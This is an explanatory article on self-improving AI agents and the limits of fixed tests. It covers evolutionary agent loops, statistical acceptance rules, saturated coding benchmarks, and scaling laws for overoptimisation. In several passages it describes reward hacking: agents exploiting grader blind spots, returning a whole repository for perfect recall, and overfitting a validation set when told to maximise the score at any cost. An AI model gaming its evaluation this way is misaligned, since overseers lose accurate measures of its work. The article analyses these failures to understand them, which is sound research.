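# Self-improving agents and the limits of fixed success criteria

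## What is a self-improving agent, and what does it mean for its test to be fixed?

A self-improving agent is an AI system that changes its own prompts, tools, code, memory or weights and keeps the changes that score better on some test. I. J. Good speculated in 1966 about machines that could design better machines, and EURISKO, a program from the 1980s, rewrote the rules of thumb it used to solve problems. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that EURISKO's success depended heavily on a person who read its output and removed unproductive rules. Modern systems mostly replace that person with an automatic score.

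They also have a language model at their centre. Ren and colleagues write such an agent, at time $t$, as a pair:

$$\mathcal{A}_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the model's weights and $\Sigma_t$ for the software around the model: its prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Ren and colleagues call this software the scaffold, but the more common word is harness. An agent can improve itself by retraining $\theta$ or by editing $\Sigma$. Editing $\Sigma$ is usually faster and easier to undo, and the best-known systems do not change the weights.

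Self-improvement has to last beyond the current task, so notes that an agent makes during one task and then loses do not count. Better output is not enough either. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, distinguish changes to the program being repaired from changes to the agent repairing it. An agent that fixes a bug in a customer's software has changed the software. If it then writes itself a better search tool for the next bug, it has changed itself, but Zhou and colleagues would still want evidence that the tool makes later repairs better.

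### One loop, step by step

Suppose a coding agent consists of a language model and a small Python program that lets the model run commands and edit files. A researcher gives it 60 programming problems, each with tests that a computer can run, and it solves 12. Then:

1. The agent receives its own source code, the logs of its 48 failures, and an instruction to improve itself.
2. It finds that it can only overwrite whole files, and writes a tool that replaces single lines.
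3. The edited agent attempts the same 60 problems.
4. It solves 15, so the loop keeps the edit.
5. The edited agent now receives its own source code, and the cycle starts again.

The last step makes the loop recursive. An agent that becomes a better programmer should also become better at reprogramming itself. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) comes close to this basic loop. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes it as a system that tests its agents on benchmarks and chooses the best one to produce the next version.

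The success criteria consist of the problems, the tests that grade the solutions, and the rule "count the passes". When a search uses those criteria to choose which versions of an agent to keep or modify, they are its fitness function. The version that produces the next edit is the parent. Always choosing the current best version as the parent is risky, because an edit that lowers the score by two points now may make a large gain possible later. Many systems therefore keep an archive of earlier versions and sometimes choose a lower-scoring one as the parent.

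The last part is the held-out set, the tasks that researchers keep out of the loop and use only to check its result. Without one, nobody can tell whether the agent has become a better programmer or has just adapted to those 60 problems.

### From proof to measurement

The idealised version of this loop had no test suite at all. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite helps. "Helps" has an exact meaning, a utility function such as

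$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau = time}^{T} r(\tau) \,\middle|\, s, Env\right],$$

the total reward $r$ that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life $T$, given its own state $s$ and the state of its environment. The machine searches for a proof that switching to new code now yields higher $u$ than leaving the code as it is. Leaving the code alone includes the option of finding a better rewrite later, so the machine does not simply grab the first small gain.

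Schmidhuber's Gödel machine may replace its own utility function $u$, but only if it can prove that the replacement is better according to the old one. The proof shows improvement only as measured by $u$. Schmidhuber mentions environments where the machine maximises reward by endlessly triggering a pleasure centre. There it may delete most of its own software, including the proof searcher, because doing so counts as an improvement under $u$.

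The proof is the practical obstacle, because nobody can prove that a language model will code better with an extra search tool. That depends on how its developers trained it and on the tasks it is given. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with experiments. It describes a system that edits its own Python code, meaning its tools and workflow, around a frozen model. An agent's score is the share of tasks it solves on a benchmark, either SWE-bench Verified (real bug reports from Python projects) or Polyglot (exercises in several programming languages). To save money, the system tests each new agent on 10 tasks first, and on 50 more only if it does well enough. On SWE-bench, it then tests the strongest agents on 200 tasks in total.

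Unlike the simple loop, the Darwin Gödel Machine archives every variant that runs and can still edit code, including variants that score worse than their parents. The score mainly determines which variants produce offspring. Zhang and colleagues state that the method assumes that a higher benchmark score means better coding ability and that better coding ability means better self-modification.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine disputes the second half of that assumption. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, argue that a high-scoring agent can have disappointing descendants, so they judge a candidate parent by its whole clade, that is, the agent and everything descended from it:

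$$\widehat{CMP}(a) = \frac{\text{tasks passed in the clade of } a}{\text{tasks passed} + \text{tasks failed in the clade of } a}$$

Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tasks and its two children pass 8 of 20 each. Their pooled rate is 28 in 60, or 47%. Agent B passes only 9 of 20, but its children pass 13 and 14, so their pooled rate is 36 in 60, or 60%. The search picks parents partly at random, weighted by these rates, so it favors B but still sometimes picks from lines with little evidence. As before, the agents edit their own code and are scored pass or fail on coding tasks. Wang and colleagues also assume a fixed test in their theory, in that an agent's expected result on a task does not depend on when it is run.

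*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) expands what the agent may edit. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which proposes changes, and it can rewrite both. This matters outside coding, where getting better at the task need not make an agent better at modifying itself. Learning to write better poems, for example, does not teach a program to edit Python. Besides coding, the hyperagents predict whether conferences accepted research papers, design reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot, and grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems.

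The evaluator, the task data, the underlying model, the number of rounds and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents all lie outside what a hyperagent can change. That rule gives agent $i$ the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda(\alpha_i - \alpha_{mid})}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + n_i},$$

where $\alpha_i$ is its score, $\alpha_{mid}$ the average of the three best scores in the archive, $n_i$ the number of its working children, and $\lambda$ equals 10. With $\alpha_{mid}$ at 0.5, a childless agent that scores 0.5 gets a weight of 0.5. An equally good agent with four children gets 0.1, slightly less than the 0.12 of a childless agent that scores only 0.3.

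Zhang and colleagues kept these parts fixed for safety, to keep runs comparable, and to stop agents from gaming their own evaluation. They correctly note that "every implemented system has some fixed boundary", but it matters whether the test is one of the fixed parts.

### Four things that can be fixed

*Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) found that existing self-improving agents rely mostly on fixed loops designed by humans. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), whose method lets judges evolve alongside agents, makes the narrower point that the Darwin, Huxley and hyperagent systems all keep their evaluation criterion outside the loop. But this criterion has several parts, and a designer can change one without changing the others.

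| What the agent does | Task set | Grader | Combining rule | Idea of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes bugs (Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench) | 60 bug reports, 200 for the strongest agents | The project's test suite | Share solved | A patch that cures the fault and breaks nothing |
| Reviews papers (hyperagents) | 100 papers for feedback, 100 for choosing parents | Comparison with the real decision | Share that match | Agreement with conference reviewers |
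| Designs robot rewards (hyperagents) | Walking forward, 6 repetitions | Measurement of the trained robot in simulation | Average score | A robot that moves as asked |
| Grades mathematics (hyperagents) | 100 solutions for feedback, 100 for choosing parents | Comparison with an expert's grade | Share that match | Agreement with the expert |

The task set is the easiest part of the test to see and probably the easiest to replace. It can also have more than one use. For paper review, the hyperagents experiments used one set of 100 papers to give the agent feedback, another 100 to choose the parents of new agents, and a third 100 for the final check. The coding experiments had no separate set for choosing parents, so they used the same 60 tasks for both feedback and selection and held out another 165. Zhou and colleagues warn that this sort of reuse can make adaptation to the evaluator look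 like general progress.

The rule for combining results can change whether an agent passes. If an agent succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task and gets three tries, it passes about 98% of the time when one success is enough, but only about 42% of the time when all three must succeed. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends the lenient rule for tools where one good answer suffices and the strict one where users need consistency. When a task has several graders, a designer can require all of them to pass, or add up weighted scores and set a threshold. But as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, averaging a test pass rate, a code-style check and a rubric score just creates another single number to optimise.

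The test depends on somebody's idea of what good work is, which tends to go unexamined because nobody runs it on a computer. In paper review, the hyperagents learn to predict what reviewers decided, and Zhang and colleagues note that this does not test whether the agents write good reviews. Even with new papers every year, the agents could still be learning the same narrow idea of good work.

### Tests, judges and what they stand for

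One of the two main kinds of automatic grader is the mechanical test, a check that a computer runs, such as whether a program compiles or a refund appears in the database. It takes little compute and gives the same answer every time, but it covers only what its author thought to check. A patch can pass every test and still be insecure or unreadable. A test can also fail a good solution. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result than the test's author had foreseen.

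A judge is a language model or agent that grades output, usually against a written rubric. It can assess qualities that have no mechanical test, such as tone, clarity or the completeness of a report. It can also give the same work different marks on different days, and Anthropic advises regular calibration against human experts. One system can use judges and mechanical tests at different levels. For example, a hyperagent that grades mathematics is a judge, but a mechanical test scores it by comparing its grades with human grades.

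Either way, the loop optimises a number that stands in for something else. The number is the proxy score, and the thing people want is true quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) writes the proxy score of an agent $\pi$ as $\hat{J}(\pi)$, its true quality as $J(\pi)$, and the gap between them as

$$g(\pi) = \hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi).$$

The clearest sign of trouble is a step at which $\hat{J}$ rises and $J$ falls, though a score can also rise while quality stays the same. Subtracting one from the other makes sense only when both use the same scale, so it is safer to report a pass rate and a customer rating separately. CodeProbe, a tool for scoring coding agents that appears in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives a small example of the gap between score and quality. For one day its scorer included a reward for recall, the share of relevant files that an agent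 found, so an agent could earn a perfect 1.0 by returning the entire repository.

Search makes such gaps matter more, because the more candidates it ranks, the more likely the winner is to be one the evaluator overrates. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) compares the proxy to a training set and true quality to a held-out test. Holding tasks back helps if the agent has merely adapted to particular problems, but not if the grader is flawed, because a trick that exploits the flaw on the training tasks will usually work on held-out tasks with the same grader. For example, an agent that returns the whole repository gets perfect recall on new tasks too.

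### The ceiling and the drift

One problem with a fixed test is saturation, which happens when a self-improving agent gets good enough that nearly all its variants pass nearly all the tasks. A new variant may then handle more unusual requests or write cleaner code but get the same score as its parent, so the loop has no basis for selecting it. Further rounds cost money without bringing improvement, even if the agent is capable of more.

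The other is drift, in which the score no longer follows quality as it once did. The loop itself can cause this by keeping edits that raise the score without improving the work. Drift can also happen independently of the loop, when users bring different problems or expect more, and answers they now find poor still get full marks on the unchanged test.

Both failures widen the evaluation gap, the distance between what fixed success criteria can measure and how good the agent's work now is for its users. They need different repairs, because harder tasks can raise a test's ceiling but don't fix a grader that rewards the wrong thing. The score alone may not show which repair is needed, since it would stay flat both if the agent were improving beyond what the test can measure and if its work were getting worse in ways the test doesn't check.

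## Why does improvement stop when an agent outgrows its test?

Improvement stops when scores saturate because the search can tell its variants apart only by their scores. For example, the hyperagents' rule for choosing parents separates agents with equal scores only by how many children they have, so the search spreads its budget over good and mediocre lineages alike.

When Iacob and colleagues ran a long search with a fixed evaluation, it stalled because every candidate in a strong population looked about the same. They write that a test defines progress as well as measuring it.

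### Which tasks carry information

Suppose a test has 100 tasks. Every current variant passes the same 90 and fails another six, so the search runs 100 tasks but can distinguish variants on only four. The six tasks that are too hard are as useless for comparison as the 90 that are too easy, because a variant that nearly solves a hard task gets the same zero as one that gets nowhere.

Developers who train a model's weights face the same problem. In one common form of reinforcement learning, the trainer samples several answers to a prompt and rewards each one by how far its score is above or below the group's average. If the answers are all right or all wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *From Search to Signal* (Yuan, Zhou and Tang, 2026) describes how one training method, DAPO, samples extra prompts and discards those whose answers are all right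 or all wrong.

### The arithmetic of a nearly full score

Few tests reach the point where every variant gets exactly the same result. The trouble starts well before that. Suppose an agent passes each task with probability $p$, independently of the others. Its score on $N$ tasks will average $p$, but it will vary from run to run by roughly one standard error:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

If two agents with pass rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ each attempt $N$ tasks, the standard error of the gap between their scores is

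$$SE_{gap} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{N}}.$$

An edit that halves an agent's failures is harder to detect when the agent already fails rarely. If the failure rate drops from 50% to 25%, the agent's score on 100 tasks rises by 25 points. The standard error of that difference is 6.6 points, so the gain is about 3.8 standard errors, and hardly any search would miss it. If the failure rate drops from 5% to 2.5%, the score rises by only 2.5 points, with a standard error of 2.7, so the gain is about 0.9 standard errors. In nearly a quarter of such comparisons, the better agent would tie or score lower.

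| Failure rate before and after the edit | Gap in score | Gap in standard errors, on 100 tasks | Tasks needed for a gap of two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 25% | 25 points | 3.8 | 28 |
| 20% to 10% | 10 points | 2.0 | 100 |
| 5% to 2.5% | 2.5 points | 0.9 | 460 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 0.5 points | 0.4 | 2,380 |

In each row, the edit halves the failure rate, but detecting that improvement takes more tasks as the starting failure rate falls. If $f$ is the failure rate before the edit, a gap of two standard errors takes $24/f - 20$ tasks. Running the same 100 tasks several times helps if the failures are random, but it adds nothing on tasks that an agent always passes.

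A search can detect improvement somewhat better by comparing two agents task by task, since both attempt the same problems. It ignores tasks on which they agree and counts how often each agent wins when they disagree. But the ceiling remains, because if an agent fails five tasks in 100, the best any successor can do is win those five and lose none. If the two agents were equally good, five disagreements would all favor the successor by chance one time in 32, the same odds as five heads in a row from a fair coin. The test can't give stronger evidence of improvement than that, even for a perfect agent.

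### Selection by luck

When real differences are hard to detect, chance decides more of the selections. If ten variants all have a true pass rate of 95%, they will score from about 90% to 99% on 100 tasks, and the best of the ten will score about 98% on average. A loop that keeps the top scorer will then record a gain of about three points, even though the agent has not improved.

This also makes later progress harder. Suppose the next edit raises the true rate to 97%. The new agent has only about a one-in-five chance of scoring above 98%, so a loop that compares it with the old, lucky record will usually reject it. Testing the parent again alongside each child would fix this, but it would require more testing in every round.

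Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, use the term "winner's curse" for the gap between the winning candidate's score and its performance on fresh data. After the search ends, their method freezes a shortlist of candidates and repeatedly splits a separate pool of tasks in two, using one part to weight the candidates and the other to score the result. This gives a more accurate final score but does not improve the choices made during the search.

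A self-improving agent can accept many useless or harmful changes. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) had agents edit their own harness for 30 rounds, using two models on two question-answering benchmarks and one coding benchmark. Under the simplest rule, which accepts any candidate that scores higher on the validation tasks, an average of 45.59% of accepted updates brought no improvement on held-out tasks.

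In one of their cases, a candidate did better than its parent on four of 40 sample coding problems, worse on two, and the same on 34. Its average score rose from 60.5% to 64.5%, and the loop accepted it. If each of the six differences had been equally likely to go either way, at least four would have favored the candidate about a third of the time. On 300 held-out problems, the candidate averaged 67.00%, down from its parent's 75.07%. The edit had changed one instruction, and the change may have encouraged the agent to stop once its program matched the first example in the problem statement.

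Gao and colleagues' method, TRUST, adds up evidence task by task and accepts a candidate only when the evidence passes a threshold. It cut the share of non-improving updates to 2.78%, but the final result was only slightly better. Averaged over the six combinations of model and benchmark, the agents gained 24.84 points with TRUST and about 23.6 with the simple rule. The agents performed poorly at first, so there were big improvements to find, and those outweighed the bad updates. Near the maximum score, real gains are smaller and luck probably matters more.

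A stricter rule doesn't solve the problem either. Gao and colleagues also tried two gates that limit the chance of even one false acceptance in the whole run. One never accepted an update, and the other accepted three across all its runs. TRUST accepted nothing on one benchmark when they set its tolerance for small losses to zero. When the test provides too little information, a lenient rule accepts noise, but tightening it leaves few or no updates.

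### Using the same tasks round after round

Most loops use the same tasks in every round, which creates a further problem. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) separates three sources of false promotions, which are unhelpful changes that a loop accepts. The first is picking the best of several candidates, which favors those that scored well by luck. The second is repeating the test over many rounds, which gives unhelpful changes more chances to pass by luck. Both would happen even with new tasks each time. The third is reusing the tasks, because the agent proposes its next edit after seeing how the last one did on them. After 50 rounds, the test has partly shaped the agent, and the usual statistical checks no longer apply because they assume that nobody used the test data to build the candidate.

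In an extreme case, Gao and colleagues gave a self-improvement loop 20 fixed questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They used the same questions to suggest edits and to judge those edits. The score on those 20 questions rose by 24.44 points. The score on 100 separate test questions rose by 5.06 points after the first round, but by round ten it had fallen to 2.15 points below its starting value.

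Part of the cause was a memory entry the agent stored after failing a question about a Lady Gaga remix album. The entry contained the question with its correct answer and sources, so the agent got that question right the next time. But the agent also retrieved the entry for a test question about a South Korean boy group's debut album, because both questions contained the word "album". This changed which paragraphs the agent read, and it no longer read the one identifying who had formed the group. The agent still gave the right answer, but with the wrong evidence, and its score on that question went from 1 to 0.

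There is also good evidence that repeatedly using one test does not always cause serious overfitting. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had a research agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus develop machine learning models for eight datasets while repeatedly checking its models against one validation set. When the agent saw only the scores, its results on validation and held-out data stayed close together on all eight. Studies of human researchers' work have found similar results. Bertran and colleagues cite Recht and colleagues (2019), who built new test sets for two famous image benchmarks. Accuracy dropped, but improvements on the old tests mostly carried over to the new ones. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) found little sign of serious overfitting in more than 100 machine learning competitions.

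Bertran and colleagues explain this by how little information gets from the validation set into the final model. If all the information a search takes from $n$ validation examples can lead it to at most $M$ different models, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the measured error of every one of them lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true error. They tested a version in which the agent learns one thing about each model it submits, namely whether the model beat the previous best. The agent did as well as with full scores, or slightly better. With 50 submissions, at most seven improvements and 5,000 examples, the formula guarantees an accuracy estimate within about 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 points for the seventh.

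When Bertran and colleagues gave the agent the validation examples themselves and told it to maximise its score whatever it took, it overfit. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one.

The good results differ from the bad ones in how many examples the loop reuses and how much it sees of them. Bertran and colleagues used validation sets of 5,000 to 50,000 examples, while Gao and colleagues used 20, with detailed feedback. Self-improving coding agents are closer to the second case, with perhaps 60 tasks and full logs of every failure. Even if such an agent received only yes-or-no feedback, the formula would guarantee its first score only to within about 22 points, and its seventh to within 43. These are worst-case figures, and actual errors are usually much smaller, but a test of 60 tasks is too small to rule out large ones.

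Sun and colleagues built a method, REUSE, that returns only the decision to promote or reject and requires more evidence as the search goes on. They tested it in 200-round runs of a loop in which a small language model proposed changes to a program that classifies forest cover. With 2,000 evaluation examples, a rule that promotes the best candidate whenever it shows any gain made 75 false promotions in 30 runs, nearly a fifth of all its promotions, while REUSE made none. But the final classifiers were almost equally good, with gains of 7.04 and 7.02 points. As with TRUST, the bad promotions did little harm while there was plenty left to improve.

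REUSE has a price that bears directly on plateaus. The smallest improvement it can reliably detect is about

$$\Delta_{min} = \sqrt{\frac{2d\,\ln(2/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of evaluation tasks, $d$ is the share of tasks on which the old and new agents get different results, and $\delta$ is the error allowance for this particular comparison. That allowance shrinks with every round and every promotion. Take 2,000 tasks, 10% disagreement, eight candidates a round and a total error allowance of 5%. In the first round REUSE can detect an improvement of about 2.7 points. By round 100, after five promotions, the improvement has to be about 6.9 points. Real gains usually get smaller as an agent gets better, so sooner or later they fall below the threshold. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a class of similar rules, some such growth in the threshold is unavoidable.

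### Other reasons for a plateau

A flat score may mean that the language model inside the agent has reached its limit, so that no change of prompts or tools would help, rather than that the agent has outgrown its test. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied harness evolution on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents solve from a command line. They evolved harnesses for three models on 45 of the tasks, used another ten to choose the best harness, and tested it on the remaining 34. On average, the evolved harness scored 63.2%, the same as the original.

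They suggest that the remaining failures may come from the model, or that the benchmark isn't very sensitive to the harness, since a basic prompt and a command-line tool are enough for most of the solvable tasks. The model's limits can't explain all of these failures. When Wang and colleagues gave the unchanged agent five tries at each of the 89 tasks and counted any success, its average rose from 67.6% to 82.0%. Some of the failures therefore came from unreliability, since the models could solve many of the tasks they failed on a single try.

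Wang and colleagues then tested agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games whose rules the agent has to work out for itself. Letting the agent revise its harness while it played raised the average score from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8, and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra. The games differ from Terminal-Bench in several ways, including more detailed feedback, so the result doesn't prove that having more room to improve made the difference. But Wang and colleagues chose these two models partly because they were not strong enough to saturate the games. A separate system using Claude Opus 5.0 had already reported perfect scores on all 25 public games, so a test can still measure improvement in weaker agents after a stronger one has reached the maximum score.

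The search procedure may also be stuck. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Agentic Evolution*, tested this with AEvo, in which a meta-agent watches a search and changes how it works, such as how it picks parents or what feedback it uses. The meta-agent cannot change the evaluator or look inside it. One task was to make a program for a simulated processor run in as few clock cycles as possible.

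On this task, searches with fixed procedures improved for a while and then flattened out. After 100 rounds, the best result of OpenEvolve, one such system, was 2,411 cycles. Hyperagents, which can rewrite their own improvement code, also flattened out, and their best result was 3,015. AEvo reached 1,138 cycles in round 99, and 1,121 when the researchers extended the run to 200 rounds. The test was the same throughout, so the plateau in the other searches came from the way they searched. (These figures are the best of three runs, so they contain some luck of their own, and with a different model AEvo reached only 1,519.)

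AEvo also did better on two benchmarks with fixed tasks. It scored 53.8% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 44.3% for the best rival, and 47.0% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, compared with 36.0%. Each round cost about three times as much. In one ARC-AGI-2 run, the search got stuck, so the meta-agent dropped old feedback and sampled more varied attempts. This led to a stronger agent, but the meta-agent's next two revisions made things worse.

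AEvo's late gains were possible because a cycle count, unlike a pass rate, does not stop at 100%. A slightly faster program always gets a slightly better score, so candidates could still get different scores long after the other searches had stalled. Another task in the same study, fitting 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii, did have a ceiling. AEvo, hyperagents and OpenAI's coding agent Codex all ended up at 2.6359, and a better search procedure could only reach that number sooner.

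### A benchmark that ran out

SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark behind the Darwin Gödel Machine's best-known results, is a clear case of an exhausted test. OpenAI released it in August 2024 with 500 bug reports from open-source Python projects, which expert engineers had filtered from a larger set. AI companies soon used it as a standard measure of coding ability. In the six months before OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* on February 23, 2026, the top score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark.

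OpenAI engineers audited 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of them had serious flaws. In one, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. Other tests checked for features that the task descriptions did not request.

That makes about 82 flawed tasks in a set of 500. If an agent had no honest way to pass any of them, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best model was already within three points of that. A self-improving agent would have the same problem. About ten tasks in a typical sample of 60 would be flawed, and their results would be almost no help in identifying the better variant.

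A model could also get past that ceiling without being a better programmer. The bug reports and their fixes are public, and all the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of them from memory. OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included details from the software's later release notes. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training. It stopped reporting the scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

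The technology news site The Decoder noted that OpenAI might have a strategic interest here, since a contaminated benchmark can inflate its rivals' scores. The suspicion is reasonable, but OpenAI published specific examples, and its own model was among those with leaked answers.

The replacement, Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro, did not last long. It has 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, also moved its public dashboard to the new benchmark, and CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the leading models were approaching the ceiling of earlier tests. But within eight months the top score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported another audit, in which AI agents under human supervision found that 27.4% of the tasks were broken, and software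 engineers reviewing the tasks separately put the figure at 34.1%.

If a model passes 80.3% of the tasks and at least 27.4% are broken, then the broken tasks it passed make up at least 7.7% of the total. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass, and a model might pass others by guessing what the hidden tests require. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and called for new benchmarks that experienced software developers write specifically for testing AI models.

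## Can the score keep rising while the work gets no better?

Yes, a test can reward something other than good work even when scores are far below the maximum. A self-improving loop will then raise its score steadily while its users see no improvement. Researchers call this reward hacking, or overoptimisation when quality falls as the score rises.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* defines the proxy score and true quality as averages. Let $R(x, y)$ be the true quality of output $y$ on task $x$, and $\hat{R}(x, y)$ the score that a grader gives it. For an agent $\pi$,

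$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)], \qquad \hat{J}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[\hat{R}(x,y)].$$

The averages are taken over the tasks and the agent's outputs on them. The gap $g$ is still $\hat{J}$ minus $J$, so a positive gap means that the test overrates the agent. A positive gap is harmless unless some behaviors can widen it.

### Which errors do harm

If a grader gives every output 0.1 more than it deserves, the ranking is still right, so the loop keeps the same versions that a perfect grader would have kept.

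Random error is more costly, but it does not reverse progress. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score that equals true quality plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. If an output scores one point above average, its true quality is on average

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

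points above average. When the two variances are equal, half of any apparent gain is real and the rest is luck. More searching still finds better outputs, only more slowly than the score suggests.

The serious errors are those that depend on what the agent does. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives an exact example with five possible answers to a task:

| Answer | How often the agent gives it | True quality | Score |
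|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

An engineer who checked this grader on ordinary answers would find it reassuring, since its score is within 0.1 of the truth on 96% of what the agent produces. But suppose the agent now draws several answers and returns the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n. The averages then change as follows:

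| Answers drawn | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Score and quality rise together up to eight draws. After that, the agent increasingly chooses the rare bad answers d and e, and with 100 draws quality is slightly lower than with one. If the grader had simply added 0.1 to every answer's true quality, 100 draws would almost certainly have produced answer c, with a quality of 0.90.

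In the same example, if a different grader overrates the common answer a, more selection lowers quality from the start instead of first raising it.

### Compression, amplification and mutual adaptation

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Proxy Compression Hypothesis, which explains such failures through three dynamics. The first is compression. People want many things from a piece of work, and a grader reduces them to one number, so very different work can get the same score. For example, a checker that reads only the final answer gives a valid proof and an invented one the same score if both reach that answer.

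The search amplifies answers that exploit a grader's blind spots, because it moves the agent toward whatever scores well and such answers are often the easiest way to score. In the example above, answer e goes from 1 in 200 outputs to 99 in 100.

Mutual adaptation happens when the grader changes too. Its owners notice an exploit and repair the grader, the agent adapts to the repaired version, and the two may end up with the same blind spots. In a loop with an unchanging test, only compression and amplification occur until somebody repairs the test.

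Wang, Tian and colleagues present reward hacking as an inevitable result of this process. That seems too strong. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that a single number can sometimes rank results exactly as the task requires. For example, if people only care how fast a correct program runs, a cycle count measures almost everything they care about.

### The rise and fall in model training

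The best-known measurements come from work on training language models. Developers often train them with a reward model, a network that has learned from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied what happens when a language model is optimised too hard against such a predictor. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They had this "gold" model compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on the results. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models while tracking the gold score.

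They measured the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from where it started. The gold score followed one of two curves, depending on the method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The proxy score keeps rising after the gold score peaks, both under best-of-n and under reinforcement learning (RL), which changes the model's weights. The constant $\alpha$ describes how much early optimisation raises the gold score, and $\beta$ how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at a distance of $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under RL, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance.

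The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 draws, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation but reached its peak at almost the same distance. Because the gold score fell, the simple independent noise described above cannot fully explain the results.

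Later work has extended the result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the possible gain depends on the amount of data behind the proxy. They prove that the gain in true quality is at most

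$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread in quality among possible answers, $K$ the permitted KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation cannot raise the limit, and it may do damage. More data helps only slowly. With $p = 1$, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by about 38%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the predicted form fitted well, explaining 97% to 99% of the variation. The proof does not cover test suites, but it suggests that a small test can support only a limited amount of searching.

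Even with written criteria, the score can keep rising while the work gets no better. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained a language model on medical questions, with a cheap judge scoring its answers against a fixed list of criteria for each question. Every 20 steps, both this judge and a stronger one graded the model on a separate set of medical questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. If the training judge had only been too generous by a constant amount, its scores would have been higher but would still have fallen along with the stronger judge's.

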